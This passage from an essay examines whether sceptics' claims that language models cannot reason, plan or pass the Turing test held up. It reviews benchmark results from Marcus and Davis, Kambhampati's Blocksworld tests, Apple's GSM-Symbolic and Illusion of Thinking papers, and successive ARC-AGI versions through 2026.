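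### Grape juice, a table and an apple

Marcus and Davis also tested language models with short stories. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) includes six that GPT-3 continued badly. In one, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained trousers wears a bathing suit to court.

In "GPT-3, Bloviator" (2020), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis claimed that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more". More broadly, they claimed that more data makes a model more fluent but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". They knew that GPT-3 could answer their question about grape juice correctly when it was multiple-choice and had a long introduction, but they objected that nobody could tell beforehand which wording would work.

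Marcus and Davis (2020) published all the experiments behind their magazine article in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. It lists 157 runs, of which they counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They call these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the stories to be hard and had dropped any that a game based on GPT-3 handled well. They ran most stories through GPT-3 twice, at different settings. GPT-3 failed the grape juice story every time, but it succeeded in another run on at least two of the six stories presented as failures in the magazine. In one of these, the story was about getting a dining table through a door. GPT-3's output in the magazine was to cut the door in half with a table saw, while its output in the other run was the sensible answer that you would have to take the table apart.

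Marcus and Davis have sometimes rechecked their old examples. On the website for their 2019 book, *Rebooting AI*, they reported that by that August Amazon's image labelling had improved significantly, a Google book-search tool had got worse at finding Judas, and Google Translate still translated a French sentence about eating an avocado for lunch as one about eating a lawyer. The page has no later rechecks. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed when Marcus tested it, a 2022 version of GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. Davis tested GPT-3 on new stories that year. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), he says that he somewhat favoured failures when choosing which to publish, though most of what he tried did fail. He was confident, however, that GPT-3 would do well on Winograd schemas.

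The topics in Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* show how much AI systems improved. In 2016 he was finding Google Translate's errors on simple sentences, and in 2020 GPT-3's errors about everyday life. By July 2025 he was giving ChatGPT problems from high school and introductory university mathematics, while image generators still had trouble with unusual body parts. It is reasonable for a critic to test whatever is still hard, but a reader who sees only the newest failures will not learn that chatbots now handle the grape juice problem easily. The narrow claims about GPT-3 are still true of that model. The broad claim about trust is harder to judge, since Marcus and Davis did not say how reliable a model would have to be.

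LeCun's claim about the pushed table covered every model trained on text, however large. It was doubtful when he made it. More than a year earlier, in Marcus and Davis's tests, GPT-3 was given a prompt in which someone put a sack of potatoes on top of the flour, and it continued that you would need to move the potatoes first. That is not quite LeCun's question, but it involves the same sort of knowledge, and GPT-3 was trained only on text. Later chatbots answer his own question correctly, so text evidently contains enough to learn that a moving table carries the things on it. This does not settle whether text contains enough for a robot to clear the table, and LeCun's wider argument for learning from video does not depend on this example.

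In a March 2023 *New York Times* essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that machine learning systems in general do not propose causes or physical laws, and that their predictions would always be superficial. Such a system might describe or predict a dropped apple's fall, they wrote, but explaining it means saying that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity, which they called thinking. They also suggested that a system might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone.

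Chatbots now explain both the apple and the sentence about John. The second result counts only mildly against the essay, which had hedged its prediction with "may". The apple is a very weak test because thousands of textbooks say that things fall because of gravity, so a system could repeat the explanation without any grasp of causes. A better test would describe an invented world with an unfamiliar law and ask what would have happened if the law had been different. The essay named no such test, and if any correct answer would count as mere prediction, then no answer from a machine could refute its claim, which is also true of Searle's Chinese room argument.

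### A machine passes the Turing test

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's five-minute game, with each interrogator typing to a person and a machine at the same time. The 284 participants were psychology students in San Diego and people recruited online, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand.

Two of the models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1, played under two sets of instructions. The short set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The long set also told it to play a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses slang, writes very short messages and doesn't know much about the world. For comparison, the researchers included an older LLM, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

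| System | Instructions | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | With character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Short | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Short | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its own rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Short | 21% |

In both groups, people judged GPT-4.5 in character to be the human, over the actual person, significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Both newer models passed the 30% mark in Turing's forecast even without the character. But ELIZA fooled 27% of the online group, which suggests that Turing's mark is low.

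This result changed few minds, partly because few critics had said it would. Searle's argument had assumed a perfect performance 45 years earlier. Many researchers had lost respect for the test long before a machine passed it. From the early 1990s the Loebner Prize rewarded chatbots that relied on tricks, and in 1995 Minsky urged its founder to "revoke his stupid prize", as Gonçalves recounts. The same year two other researchers gave a talk called *Turing Test Considered Harmful*. Those who discounted the test on such grounds in 2025 were not raising the standard because a machine had met it.

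Jones and Bergen conclude that their Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and is not a direct test of intelligence. GPT-4.5 knew just as much about language with the short instructions as with the long ones, but it succeeded twice as often when the long ones gave it a character to play. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen add that tricks of style cannot fully explain the result, since the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

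Gonçalves also sees the AI effect here. He argues that Turing wanted average people as interrogators in part because experts who can explain how a machine works are reluctant to call it intelligent. He asks who, before machines mastered language, would have said that learning and using it required no intelligence. That is a fair question to ask anyone who once treated conversation as the mark of thought. But many of the people most likely to be impressed had been using chatbots for years by then. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Quanta Magazine that he had his "career-existential crisis" in 2020, when it seemed to him that he could use GPT-3 to reproduce in a month what had taken a doctoral student five years.

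In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a much harder version of the Turing test by 2029. Each staked $10,000, with the winnings going to charity. Their rules call for three judges, three human players and one machine. Each judge interviews each of the four by text for two hours, so the machine is interviewed for six hours in total. To pass, it must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

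Jones and Bergen's games do not meet the bet's terms, and its deadline has not arrived. Their typical game had eight messages, whereas the bet gives judges time to ask about a childhood and return to it an hour later. That is closer to the "sufficiently sensitive test" that Bender and Koller had in mind. Kapor based his prediction on the argument that people draw on the experience of having a body and emotions, which a machine cannot get from reading. If he loses under these rules, that argument will be much harder to defend.

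## Did the claims that language models cannot reason or plan hold?

Claims about planning are easier to check than claims about reasoning, because a computer can carry out a plan step by step to test whether it reaches the goal. Planning was also central to LeCun's case against autoregressive LLMs. In a post that Gizmodo quotes, he denied that they had the ability to plan, or "anything close to it". In another post, LeCun (2023) predicted that bigger models and more training data would not fix this.

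### Blocks with misleading names

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, led the group that tested such claims most persistently. In 2022 most of the evidence that LLMs could plan came from common-sense tasks. A chatbot that gives good instructions for making tea may have planned them, or may be recalling one of the many versions on the web. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) therefore used the kind of problems set in competitions between planning programs.

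The best-known planning test is Blocksworld. The solver has to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table into the required stacks, lifting one block at a time and only if nothing is on top of it. If block A is on block B and the goal is B on A, the plan has four steps: lift A off B, put A on the table, pick up B, and put B on A.

Blocksworld has been a textbook example for decades, so a model might have learned solutions from its training data. The group therefore made Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules under misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The new names make no difference to a planning program, which treats them as arbitrary labels, but a system that relies on familiar wording should do much worse.

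Early results favoured the sceptics, as GPT-3 and the other models of 2022 were poor at producing plans. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported that GPT-4 solved 210 (35%) of 600 problems with three to five blocks, but only one in the Mystery version, which gives the same problems misleading names. The highest LLM score on the ordinary version was 63%, by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and no LLM reached 5% on the Mystery version.

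They also predicted that a model able to combine steps of reasoning would do much better on Mystery Blocksworld if the prompt explained which name stood for which action, since LLMs translate well. A large improvement would have counted against their view, but GPT-4 scored only 10% with this help. They took such results as evidence that LLMs work by "approximate retrieval", finding and adapting something close to their training data.

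In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. The group tested it within a week. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. On a new version that used random strings as names, where earlier models had scored zero, it solved 37.3%. It solved only 24% of a set of larger problems with six to twenty blocks. When the group made the goal impossible to reach, o1-preview recognized this only 27% of the time, and in 54% of cases it wrote a full plan that could not work.

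### Was the "large reasoning model" a moved goalpost?

The title of the 2024 paper keeps the old claim about LLMs and adds a question about large reasoning models (LRMs). This looks convenient, because the group put a system that most people would call an LLM in a different category just after it had done what the group doubted LLMs could do.

Kambhampati and his co-authors answered that o1 was "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". Their argument had been about standard autoregressive LLMs, which they saw as retrievers, while OpenAI seemed to have trained o1 to reason. OpenAI kept the details secret, so they guessed that o1 had an extra stage of reinforcement learning and a procedure for exploring different lines of reasoning before answering.

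Only the first guess looks necessary in hindsight. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that matched o1 on many tests. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to an ordinary LLM, without separate search, so the difference came from the training, not the architecture.

Kambhampati can be defended against the charge of moving the goalposts. His explanation concerned what models learn from imitating text, and reinforcement learning adds something else. His group also kept its old test and promptly reported the jump in o1's score, calling it "a quantum improvement". But the group also began to ask for low cost and a guarantee of correctness, neither of which it had measured before. A hundred problems cost $42 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, while a planning program called Fast Downward solved all 600 test problems on a personal computer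 in about a quarter of a second each. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) repeated both complaints and showed that a separate program that checks o1's plans can supply the missing guarantee. These complaints are good reasons not to use o1 for stacking blocks, but they don't show that it cannot plan.

### LLMs against planning programs

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much harder comparison, which they later updated with newer models. They generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. A program checked every plan, and the LLMs could not use tools. The researchers also ran each problem with random strings in place of all the names.

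| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than Scorpion Maidu, one of the best specialized planning programs, which won a track at the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini did almost as well when the names were meaningless.

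Gemini may still have recognized some of the puzzles. Its written reasoning shows that, from structure alone, it often identified four of the eight kinds, including Sokoban, in which a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse. It never identified the other four. With random names, it lost seven of 141 problems on the kinds it never identified and seven of 104 on the kinds it did. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost a larger share on the kinds it did not identify.

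The claim that LLMs cannot plan is therefore false if it includes reasoning models, at least for puzzles whose rules the prompt states in full. The planning programs still solved about twice as many problems as Gemini in Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration. They also used a tiny fraction of the computing power, and they are still well ahead at finding the shortest plan, which this comparison did not require.

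LeCun was partly right. GPT-4.1, a large LLM without extra training in reasoning, solved only 20 problems, which fits his prediction that size and data would not be enough. But he attributed the limits to autoregressive LLMs in general, and the models that solved more than 200 problems are also autoregressive LLMs. He could still argue that the model is given the rules of each puzzle's world, while he wants machines that learn such rules for themselves.

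### Gears in a row and in a ring

LeCun's best-known test of reasoning was a puzzle about gears. In March 2023 he described a row of gears, each meshing with the next, and asked which way one would turn if someone turned another clockwise. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so counting the gears is enough to solve it. People soon posted correct answers from GPT-4, which had just come out.

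LeCun then offered a harder version with seven gears in a ring, asking which way gear 7 would turn if gear 3 turned clockwise. Following the motion through gears 4, 5 and 6 implies that gear 7 turns clockwise, but following it through gears 2 and 1 implies that it turns anticlockwise, so the ring is jammed and nothing turns. GPT-4 tended to miss this. In one widely shared exchange, it answered correctly after the user told it to think carefully and added that the question came from Yann LeCun, who doubted the power of AIs like it.

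Aptitude tests often include rows of gears, so changing the puzzle to a ring was a reasonable way to test whether GPT-4 had merely remembered the answer. But the ring is also a trick question that would fool many people, and LeCun had not said what he would concede if a model solved it. Current reasoning models solve it without the hint, but this is weak evidence of reasoning because both puzzles have been on the web for years.

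A few months later, *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) reached a similar verdict based on 21 problems. Like Marcus's claims about GPT-2, the verdict is about a specific model, so results from later models can't refute it, though anyone with access to GPT-4 could have tried the problems again.

### Five small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, into templates. They filled in each template 50 times with new names and numbers. A model that had memorized the original problems should do worse on the new versions. Most of the 25 models tested did, but by very different amounts. Google's small Gemma2-9b fell from 87% to 79%, while GPT-4o scored 95% on both sets.

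In a second test, the team added details that make no difference to the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and a version of Llama 3 both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On questions like this, accuracy fell to 63% for GPT-4o, 77% for o1-preview and 18% for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. The team suggested that current LLMs cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

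The first test supports this only weakly. Critics argued in 2025 that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used the wrong significance test, and the team now accepts that the differences are not significant under the critics' assumptions. The drops in the second test are much too large to be chance, but some of its questions would mislead people too. In one, the reader has to work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. People rarely mention a plan that is irrelevant to their question, so a reader could easily subtract the donated items. The team did not test any schoolchildren, though it wrote that a schoolchild who really understood mathematics would not vary so much when only the names changed.

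Newer models are much better at ignoring misleading details. SimpleBench, the test with mostly hidden questions, includes many trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it. Its makers used to state on its website that these people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they had crossed this out by November 2026.

### How many disks?

In June 2025, several of the same Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

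*The Illusion of Thinking* tested models including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of increasing size. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly perfect with five disks and broke down at around eight. As the puzzles approached the size where a model failed, the model wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of room for more. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The paper concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus called it "truly embarrassing" that LLMs could not reliably solve a puzzle that a bright seven-year-old can manage with practice.

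Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of the objections, that some of the Apple team's River Crossing puzzles had no solution, was plainly correct. In this puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat to cross a river, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own is there too. The Apple team had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible, and the models got zero for not solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that a boat for three can take at most five pairs across, while a boat for four can take any number.

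Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from a revised version. They wrote that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" beyond five pairs, where the puzzle has no solution. But they also noted that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in just 11 moves.

Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000 tokens available to Claude are enough for a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk one, and the Apple team removed the larger cases. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they cut their answers short, as stated in some of their outputs. Shortened answers cannot fully explain the failures, because with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40.

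A formula that Lawsen mentions in passing may explain more. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, it makes n correct moves in a row with probability pⁿ. With p at 99%, it would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and ten disks practically never. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is as good at each move as before. The Apple team replied to a similar objection by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, but the model's accuracy still collapsed. This rules out unlucky word choices, but not a small, steady rate of mistakes. Such a rate would not explain the failures on 11-move river crossings, which the team thought might be due to a shortage of examples on the web.

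*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of one of these mistakes, in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempted a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle without extended reasoning. It made 22 correct moves, then put a disk on top of a smaller one. It continued with illegal moves and marked the puzzle as finished at move 63, although the puzzle needs 127 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. Textbooks are full of such programs, so this is poor evidence of reasoning. Later results on long plans are better evidence. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 problems in Blocksworld, a puzzle the Apple team had also used. GPT-5 and Gemini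 are reasoning models like those of early 2025, so whatever stopped the earlier models was hardly a fundamental barrier to the approach.

The critics differed in how much they claimed, but none of them named a score that would change their mind.

| Source | Which systems the claim covers | Refuting result named | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2023 | Autoregressive LLMs of any size | None | Against him on planning puzzles |
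| Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024 | LLMs without training in reasoning | None, but one prediction that could have failed | Mostly supports them |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024 | "Current LLMs" | None | Later models are harder to mislead |
| Shojaee and colleagues, 2025 | "Current approaches" | None | Against a fundamental barrier |

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

The best models of late 2026 still fail some questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 136 easy questions and three variants of each, 544 in all. One question, about a picture of coffee mugs, is how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. People got 91% of the original questions right, usually in a minute or two.

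The team gave each question to 18 models six times. From the results, the team calculated how often a model would be correct on a single try, and how often it would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
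| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, which has little to do with logic. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 98% of the mathematical and rule-following questions correctly in all 16 attempts. But it still made the kind of mistake that the gear ring provoked. In 8% of the wrong answers, it solved the well-known version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail, or accepted a false premise.

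Kelly and colleagues do not claim that the models lack the underlying abilities, and their data suggest that the models mostly have them. When one of the better models failed a version in a group of four, it usually got the other three right every time. But some versions are hard for nearly all models. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

Their claim is about the models they tested, and it is easy to check against new ones because they keep most of the questions private and publish a leaderboard. The scores exaggerate how often models fail easy questions in general, since the team kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong in mid-2026. The team also has no human score for consistency, because each person answered a question only once. Someone who slipped at random on 9% of answers would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth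 of the time. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and they found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, the tasks where the models did worst.

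## What happened when a critic built his own test?

François Chollet came closer than LeCun or the Apple team to naming a score that would change his mind. In 2019, while an engineer at Google, he published a definition of intelligence and a benchmark for measuring it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Two newer versions followed, and the best AI systems now do very well on all three.

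### Learning a rule from a few examples

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because engineers can produce as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. For each task, his formula roughly divides the difficulty of generalizing (how far the task is from anything the system has met) by the system's built-in knowledge plus its experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

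He therefore thought complaints about the AI effect were confused. People need general intelligence to learn to play excellent chess, but a program can play it without any. He wrote that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless the task is to pick up new skills across a broad range. He designed ARC to be such a task.

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one of the public puzzles, a 3×3 grid becomes a 9×9 one:

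```
Input        Output
■ · ■        ■ · ■ · · · ■ · ■
■ · ■        ■ · ■ · · · ■ · ■
■ ■ ·        ■ ■ · · · · ■ ■ ·
             ■ · ■ · · · ■ · ■
             ■ · ■ · · · ■ · ■
             ■ ■ · · · · ■ ■ ·
             ■ · ■ ■ · ■ · · ·
             ■ · ■ ■ · ■ · · ·
             ■ ■ · ■ ■ · · · ·
```

The output consists of nine blocks, one for each cell of the input. A block is a copy of the whole input if its cell is coloured, and empty otherwise. Remembering this rule doesn't help with the next puzzle, which may be about symmetry or counting, and Chollet kept some puzzles secret so that nobody could train on them.

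### What would a high score show?

GPT-3 scored 0% on the test in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Chollet's explanation was that an LLM stores many small programs learned from text and fetches the one that fits the prompt, but cannot combine them into a new one. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize. It offered $500,000 for a program that solved 85% of 100 hidden puzzles. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024) quotes their slogan, "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can learn whatever a person can.

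That month, Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether a model scoring 80% within a year would point towards AGI. Chollet said it quite possibly would, if nobody had trained it on material meant to anticipate the hidden puzzles. He admitted the test was imperfect, because someone who generated hundreds of millions of similar puzzles could cover enough possibilities to score highly without intelligence. This is nearly a complete condition, with a threshold and a limit on training data, although "quite possibly" leaves the concession vague.

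In the same interview, he said that OpenAI, which would soon test his condition, had set back AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived the remark as a criticism of the industry's devotion to LLMs.

In 2019 Chollet had warned that his hopes for ARC might prove as mistaken as Newell's hopes for chess, especially if the puzzles had unintelligent shortcuts. The prize's publicity was bolder. In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet (2024) wrote in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that "Deep learning is not enough to beat ARC Prize" and called ARC the only benchmark that measures progress to AGI. They expected a winner to combine deep learning, which trains large neural networks, with program synthesis, which searches for a program that fits the examples. On 5 December, with the benchmark still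 unbeaten, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) called what it measured "the essence of intelligence" in *ARC Prize 2024*.

### o3 passes

Fifteen days later, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3, had passed 85% on 100 puzzles that the organizers had kept private.

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 |
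| Average people | About 85% | About $5 |

The human score is the one Chollet had given Patel. It came from workers recruited online, who were not necessarily tested on the same puzzles. The costs for o3 are later estimates based on the price of a similar model.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called o3's result a "genuine breakthrough" and conceded that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never met, which he had said LLMs could not do. He told readers to update all their intuitions about what AI could do. By August 2025, he had also shortened his AGI forecast from about ten years to about five.

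He did not accept that o3 was AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected o3 to score below 30% on the next version of ARC, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training. His new condition for AGI was that nobody could make tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

o3 met his June condition only in part. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles exist for that purpose, but they also teach a model what ARC rules tend to be like, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training.

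### Deep learning or program synthesis?

o3 is a neural network, so it appears to have refuted "Deep learning is not enough" within two months. Chollet instead took it as support. He guessed that o3 searched through many lines of reasoning while another model judged them, and he counted each line as a program written in ordinary language. He acknowledged that this was not quite what he had recommended, because a computer cannot run such a program to check whether it works.

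The guess about search now looks doubtful, since DeepSeek-R1 reasoned well without a separate search procedure. The wider problem is that if any written chain of steps is a program, hardly any model that reasons could count against his claim. But he had not invented this reading to explain away o3, since ARC Prize had described OpenAI's earlier model o1 as going beyond pure deep learning two weeks before the o3 result. His narrower claim, that training bigger models on more text would not be enough, has held up better. In March 2026, LLMs that answered without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

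Knoop also made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, that set deep learning against program synthesis. Its exact terms and any record of a settlement are hard to find. The outcome would depend on how they defined the two approaches, because a system can combine them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM writes programs, tests them on the examples and revises its answers. The system scored 87% on the second version of ARC, a result that one bettor could credit to the neural network and the other to the programs.

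### Harder puzzles, then games

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but used rules that interact or depend on context. Even without o3, the organizers had good reason to replace the first version. Programs that tried many combinations of rules had solved up to half of it years earlier, and a large pool of low-compute competition entries could now solve 81% of it between them.

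Reasoning models began in single digits, so Chollet was right to forecast that o3 would score under 30%. The description "easy for humans" needs some qualification, because at least two people solved each puzzle but the average participant solved only about 60%. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%, which ARC Prize estimated cost 20 cents a puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25% and that three other teams also passed 85%.

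ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64×64 grid and a set of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by experimenting. The scoring is also closer to Chollet's definition. ARC-AGI-1 counted only correct answers, whereas ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people new to the game. A system scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

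The best score at launch was 0.51%, and in July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%. OpenAI objected to the official harness, the software that connects a model to the game, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With a harness that retained the model's reasoning and condensed long histories, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level.

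ARC Prize then began to report both kinds of result. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes that a model chooses to write, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is too strong, because the same model produced both scores. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the higher score is arguably fairer to compare with theirs. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies.

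| Version | Early score | Best score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Single digits | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.51% | 81.2% with the standard harness, 100% with reasoning preserved |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored the 95.8% and the 100%, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score with the standard harness. Models took five years to reach roughly human level on the first version of the test, about one year on the second and less than six months on the third. People can still make tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, but those tasks do not stay hard for long.

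The way models beat the games gives some support to Chollet's view on program synthesis. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write each game's rules as a program, check it against what happened in the game and use it to plan. This approach is much closer to what he recommended than o3 was. But Astra worked out the rules in its own symbolic shorthand, without a harness designed to make it do so.

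### Did the goalposts move?

*Summits and Goalposts* (2026) defends the new versions using Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating repairs. It argues that Chollet started from a positive account of intelligence, and that each new version specifies in advance the abilities that AI still lacks. Critics who only deny that each success was intelligent do neither. The contrast is fair, but low scores at launch are weak confirmation, because the designers were looking for tasks that current models fail. Chollet also made a riskier prediction, about which kind of system would eventually succeed, and its outcome was much more ambiguous.

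The dates are better evidence that the organizers were not reacting to a pass. They began work on ARC-AGI-2 in 2022, when LLMs were scoring close to zero, and had already started on a third version with a different format by the time of o3's result. Chollet had also warned about shortcuts in 2019 and again in June 2024. Most importantly, when o3 passed, he conceded that it had the ability the test was meant to detect. Moving the goalposts would have meant withholding that concession, so the charge fails for ARC-AGI-2.

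This criticism applies more strongly to the publicity around ARC. After o3's result, Chollet wrote that ARC was not an "acid test" for AGI and that he and his colleagues had said so dozens of times that year. But people who had read in October that it was the only benchmark measuring progress toward AGI could reasonably have expected a pass to mean more.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may test aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The scores in ARC Prize's *Results* give this some support. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored only 2.55% on the games. What it had learned about grids did not carry over, and that is a reason to change the format other than protecting a sceptical conclusion.

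Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The organization defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Testing invention fits that definition, but so would testing almost any other weakness of AI systems, so keeping the definition fixed does not by itself make each new test fair. Chollet's condition from December 2024 is stricter because it requires tasks that ordinary people find easy. If most people cannot solve the new tasks, an AI system's failure on them will not show that his condition remains unmet.

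## Who bet on their claims, and how did the bets turn out?

Since 2022 several sceptics and enthusiasts have bet on what AI would be able to do. People who bet have to agree on a task, a threshold and a date, and the loser usually pays. Chollet, by contrast, had nothing to lose by going back on his remark to an interviewer that a score of 80% would "quite possibly" point towards AGI. The sceptical side has lost three of the bets below and will probably lose a fourth. The best-known bet, between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, runs until the end of 2027.

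### Five A's out of six

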